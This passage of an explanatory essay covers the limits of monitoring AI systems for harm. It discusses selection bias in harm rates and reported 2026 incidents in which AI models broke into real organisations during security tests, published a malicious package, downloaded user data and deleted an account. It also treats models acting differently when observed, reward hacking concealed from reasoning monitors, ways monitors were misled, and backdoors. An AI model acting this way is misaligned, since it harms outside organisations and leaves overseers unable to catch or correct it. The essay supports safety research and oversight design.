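| Labelled harmful if the judge read every recorded conversation | 1.0% | +0.2 (sampling) |
| Truly harmful among the recorded conversations | 1.5% | −0.5 (wrong labels) |
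| Truly harmful among all conversations, recorded or not | 1.8% | −0.3 (unrepresentative records) |
| Truly harmful next month | 2.0% | −0.2 (later change) |

The estimate is 0.8 points too low. Resampling the records measures only sampling error, because every resample draws on the same conversations, with the same labels, from the same month. An error that affects all the resamples equally does not widen the interval.

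Selection error can be far larger than this. Suppose a system harms users in 0.1% of recorded interactions and 5% of unrecorded ones, and the operator records 80% of them. The overall harm rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.08%. If the sample contains exactly the expected number of harms, the Wilson intervals are:

| Recorded interactions read | Harmful ones found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02% to 0.56% |
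| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

None of the four intervals contains the true overall rate of 1.08%, and reading more records only makes the operator more confident in the wrong figure. This can happen without any deception by the system, because people who switch off chat history may ask about more dangerous things. If the operator assumes nothing about the unrecorded fifth, they can say only that the overall rate is between about 0.08% and 20.08%.

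### The intrusions of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment.

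In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public source of Python code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system after repeatedly trying to abandon its task.

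The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access. Staff did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The incident was not in the original 141,000 transcripts, so resampling from them could not have revealed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The staff also already knew what these four looked like, so finding them was not an independent test of the search.

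### Does being watched change behaviour?

A rate measured under monitoring applies to unmonitored behaviour only if the system acts the same way when it is not monitored. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, uses the term "observer effect" for the possibility that a system behaves differently when monitored, and cites the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only when somebody was measuring them. Advanced AI systems might likewise behave well only when they recognise that they are being monitored.

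Models can often recognise a test. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's traditional tests as tests, but that does not establish that it behaves differently when tested. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* measured differences in behaviour, but with 20 test items its evidence on harmful answers was inconclusive.

Anthropic tested the effect more directly. Researchers cut an incident's transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and had it continue. (The company calls this resampling, but it is regeneration of responses.) Some of the results:

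| Model | Text added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | Acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of continuations |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Still about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Accessed the real company's site in 69% |
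| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's explicit prohibition | 0% |

With the signs of reality added, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but its actions hardly changed. This is evidence that a model's stated view of whether it is in a test can have little effect on its behaviour, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 continuations for each version of the text. With so few, the 95% interval for the change from 69% to 67% runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 17. The continuations also all start from one transcript, so they cannot show how the model would react in other situations.

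Observation seemed to affect what Mythos 5 wrote. When researchers asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, compared with 27% when they told it that the answer was a private note.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests. In simulated versions of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. An interval around the 82% cannot show whether the model would have acted the same way in a real setting. These rates overstate the danger if it would have held back, but they may not if it would have persuaded itself that the real setting was fake too, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI.

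### Judges that cannot recognise the harm

Correcting for a judge's mistakes requires people who can recognise harm. Suppose 2% of the pharmacy assistant's answers are harmful, but half of these involve a drug interaction that neither the judge nor the pharmacists can recognise. If the judge catches all the rest, its sensitivity on the calibration set will be measured as 100%, and the corrected harm rate will be 1%. Harms that both the judge and the people miss are likely to become more common as systems' knowledge exceeds that of the people who check them.

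Training can also remove the evidence a judge relies on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures, which concern reward hacking (earning a reward through a shortcut the designers did not intend). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the fall in mentions.

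On these figures, a monitor that reads only the reasoning would be badly wrong about the trend. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The monitor could have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of about 10%. An operator who measured the judge's sensitivity only at the start would have corrected both counts by the same factor and still reported a fall.

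Stated reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The company tested a live check, which can block each action before it happens, and a monitor based on Opus 4.8 that reviews transcripts afterwards. The percentages are shares of the model's actions:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live check on each action | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
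| Later review, with reasoning | About 1% flagged | About 50% flagged | Incident caught |
| Later review, without reasoning | About 50% flagged | Not reported | Incident probably missed |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge the activity as allowed. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor corrected this error in that incident. With the internal research model, hiding the reasoning would have caused the monitor to miss an intrusion, which it caught only because the model identified the harm in its reasoning. An operator could run the review both with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if either run flags something, though this would produce more false alarms.

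A judge as capable as the system can also make this mistake. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way. The company's investigators were also misled. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September they wrote that they should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models said.

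Anthropic relied heavily on AI judges in its own assessment and could not check all their labels by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. A model that argues more persuasively could still get more lenient labels, however.

### When the future differs from the past

Even a correct rate for past behaviour may not apply to the next situation. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Running more tests of the same kinds would not have shown what Mythos 5 would do in such an exercise.

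The company had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and the company released it, which it now regards as a mistake. In later tests across 12 scenarios, an AI judge scored models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The released version averaged about 4.1, and an experimental version with more of the impossible-task training averaged about 2.8. When the first tests showed no clear difference, the company could at least have used an equivalence bound to learn how large a deterioration those tests could have missed.

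Behaviour can also change within a single run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of continuations when researchers reminded it of the limits of its task just before it acted, but in only 40% when it took three more turns after the reminder. A test that scores only the next reply would therefore make the model look much more obedient than it is over hundreds of actions.

Resampling also makes the internal research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When researchers had the model continue from the same point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the continuations. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, about 94% of runs would stop within 500 actions. If the chance instead depends on something that stays fixed throughout a run, many runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

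For newer models too, behaviour in one incident does not reliably predict behaviour in another. Opus 5 always declined to continue when given a single turn at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. It almost never declined at a similar point in the internal research model's transcript. These continuations began with another model's actions, which may have influenced Opus 5's behaviour.

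### Harms too large to learn from

Monitoring lets people learn from harms that have already happened, which works only if those harms are small enough to survive and correct. The 2026 intrusions were serious but limited. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster on each task, and carries out 1,000 independent tasks a day. It has a 97% chance of causing at least one disaster within a year, but a 74% chance of causing none in its first 30 days, so an operator could easily see nothing unusual in the first month. Ruling out rare harms takes a very large sample, which the operator could not safely collect here because each task risks a disaster.

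### From "not perfectly" to "not usefully"

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI well enough to predict some of its capabilities before they appear. He defines monitorability as a function:

M(A): I → P(U)

Here A is the AI system, I is the set of inputs it might receive, and U is the set of advanced capabilities it might show. P(U) contains every possible combination of those capabilities, so 20 capabilities give about a million combinations. A system is highly monitorable if an observer can accurately predict, for every input, which combination will appear.

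His main arguments for why this is impossible vary in strength:

- **Unexpected abilities.** Large models sometimes acquire skills that nobody trained them for. Critics reply that early forms of these skills already exist in smaller models. Yampolskiy answers that this does not help with skills that nobody thinks to test.
- **A treacherous turn.** A system might cooperate until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Its good record would then be no guide to its future behaviour.
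- **Hidden triggers.** Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can build a classifier that misbehaves on secretly altered inputs, in such a way that no efficient test can find the fault.
- **Speed and understanding.** AI systems can act faster than people can react, and a less capable observer may not understand what a more capable system is doing.

The argument about hidden triggers rests on a proof, but the proof concerns classifiers built by someone dishonest and doesn't establish how common such classifiers are. The other arguments describe real difficulties but don't show that they can't be overcome. Yampolskiy also writes that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition", but this doesn't establish whether the dangerous capabilities will be emergent in that sense.

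Yampolskiy's conclusion is about predicting a system's behaviour on every input, which is not necessary for estimating a harm rate. The pharmacy chain can use a random sample to estimate how many of its 240,000 conversations are harmful, even though it cannot predict which ones will be. An operator can also notice an intrusion without having predicted it. Yampolskiy himself calls continuous monitoring after release "crucial" for detecting drift, bias and attacks, and recommends complete logs and AI systems that monitor one another as partial remedies.

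A better argument against relying on monitoring is that the harms it misses may matter more than the ones it catches. Suppose a system causes 1,000 ordinary harms a month, each with a cost of 1, and monitoring halves them. The system might also cause a disaster with a cost of 10 million, which monitoring cannot prevent:

| Monthly chance of disaster | Expected monthly cost without monitoring | With monitoring | Reduction |
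|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11,000 | 10,500 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,010 | 510 | 50% |

Monitoring prevents the same 500 ordinary harms in both rows, so it is useful either way. But if disasters are as likely as in the top row, a good monthly report should not reassure anyone. Readers cannot tell from the report which row applies, because it would take about 3,000 months without a disaster to bring the upper bound on the probability of one down to 1 in 1,000.

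### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Some researchers think the risk of disaster is much closer to the bottom row. They see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, that people and organisations can keep under control. New methods may arrive suddenly, but turning them into products takes longer, and organisations adopt those products slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. If AI spreads this way, each stage produces records while the harms are still small, and monitoring has time to work.

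On this view, failures in use are a reason to improve ordinary safeguards. A sepsis warning tool from Epic, an American health-records company, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Supporters of this view also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do great damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

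The 2026 intrusions give this view some support. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet, an ordinary precaution, would have prevented them. It found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. PyPI dealt with the malicious package without needing to understand the model that made it.

But slow adoption gave no protection, because the intrusions happened in the company's pre-release tests. The earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. The argument from slow adoption is stronger for products such as the pharmacy assistant than for powerful models that a developer tests or uses internally.

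### What can an operator add?

An unannounced audit directly addresses selection error. In the earlier example, where 5% of unrecorded interactions were harmful, a random sample of 60 of them would have a 95% chance of containing at least one harm. A million recorded interactions could not reveal this problem. The audit works only if the system cannot tell which interactions the auditors will see, and the law or users' privacy choices may rule it out. An operator who is allowed to record everything can choose at random afterwards what to read, so the choice cannot influence the behaviour.

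It is better still if someone outside the company makes that choice. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Staff may share confidential information with the investigators. Preparing for the review led to the discovery of the fourth incident.

Readings of a model's internal activity could help when its written reasoning is unreliable. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's text indicated that the surroundings were real. The company considers this inconclusive because the tool's text is sometimes made up. All 234 actions also come from one run, so they form a single cluster and cannot show how often other runs would give the same reading.

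A similar analysis of the internal research model found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model carried on with its task, and no reliable sign of it in answers where the model chose to stop. However, there may have been only 15 answers in the second group. If so, a signal that was equally common in both groups would be absent from all 15 about half the time. For now, such readings are better suited to choosing which transcripts to investigate than to clearing a model of suspicion.

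Containment limits what a system can reach, so it can reduce harm even when every judge is mistaken. Containment also needs to be monitored, because the configuration error that left the internet reachable lasted for months. A connection to an outside address is much easier to detect than a harmful intention. But isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

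If containment fails, the operator has to stop the system quickly. Anthropic now has live monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The company reports that the monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. It built them for this kind of failure, so they may work less well on failures nobody has anticipated.

How fast monitoring needs to be depends on the case. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881 and published the package that outside machines installed at about action 1,400. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if its actions were evenly spaced, a person had at least seven hours to step in. Opus 4.7 began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company. The same calculation gives between 7 and 25 minutes, which is too short for a daily review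 and may be too short for a person to read the alarm and decide what to do.
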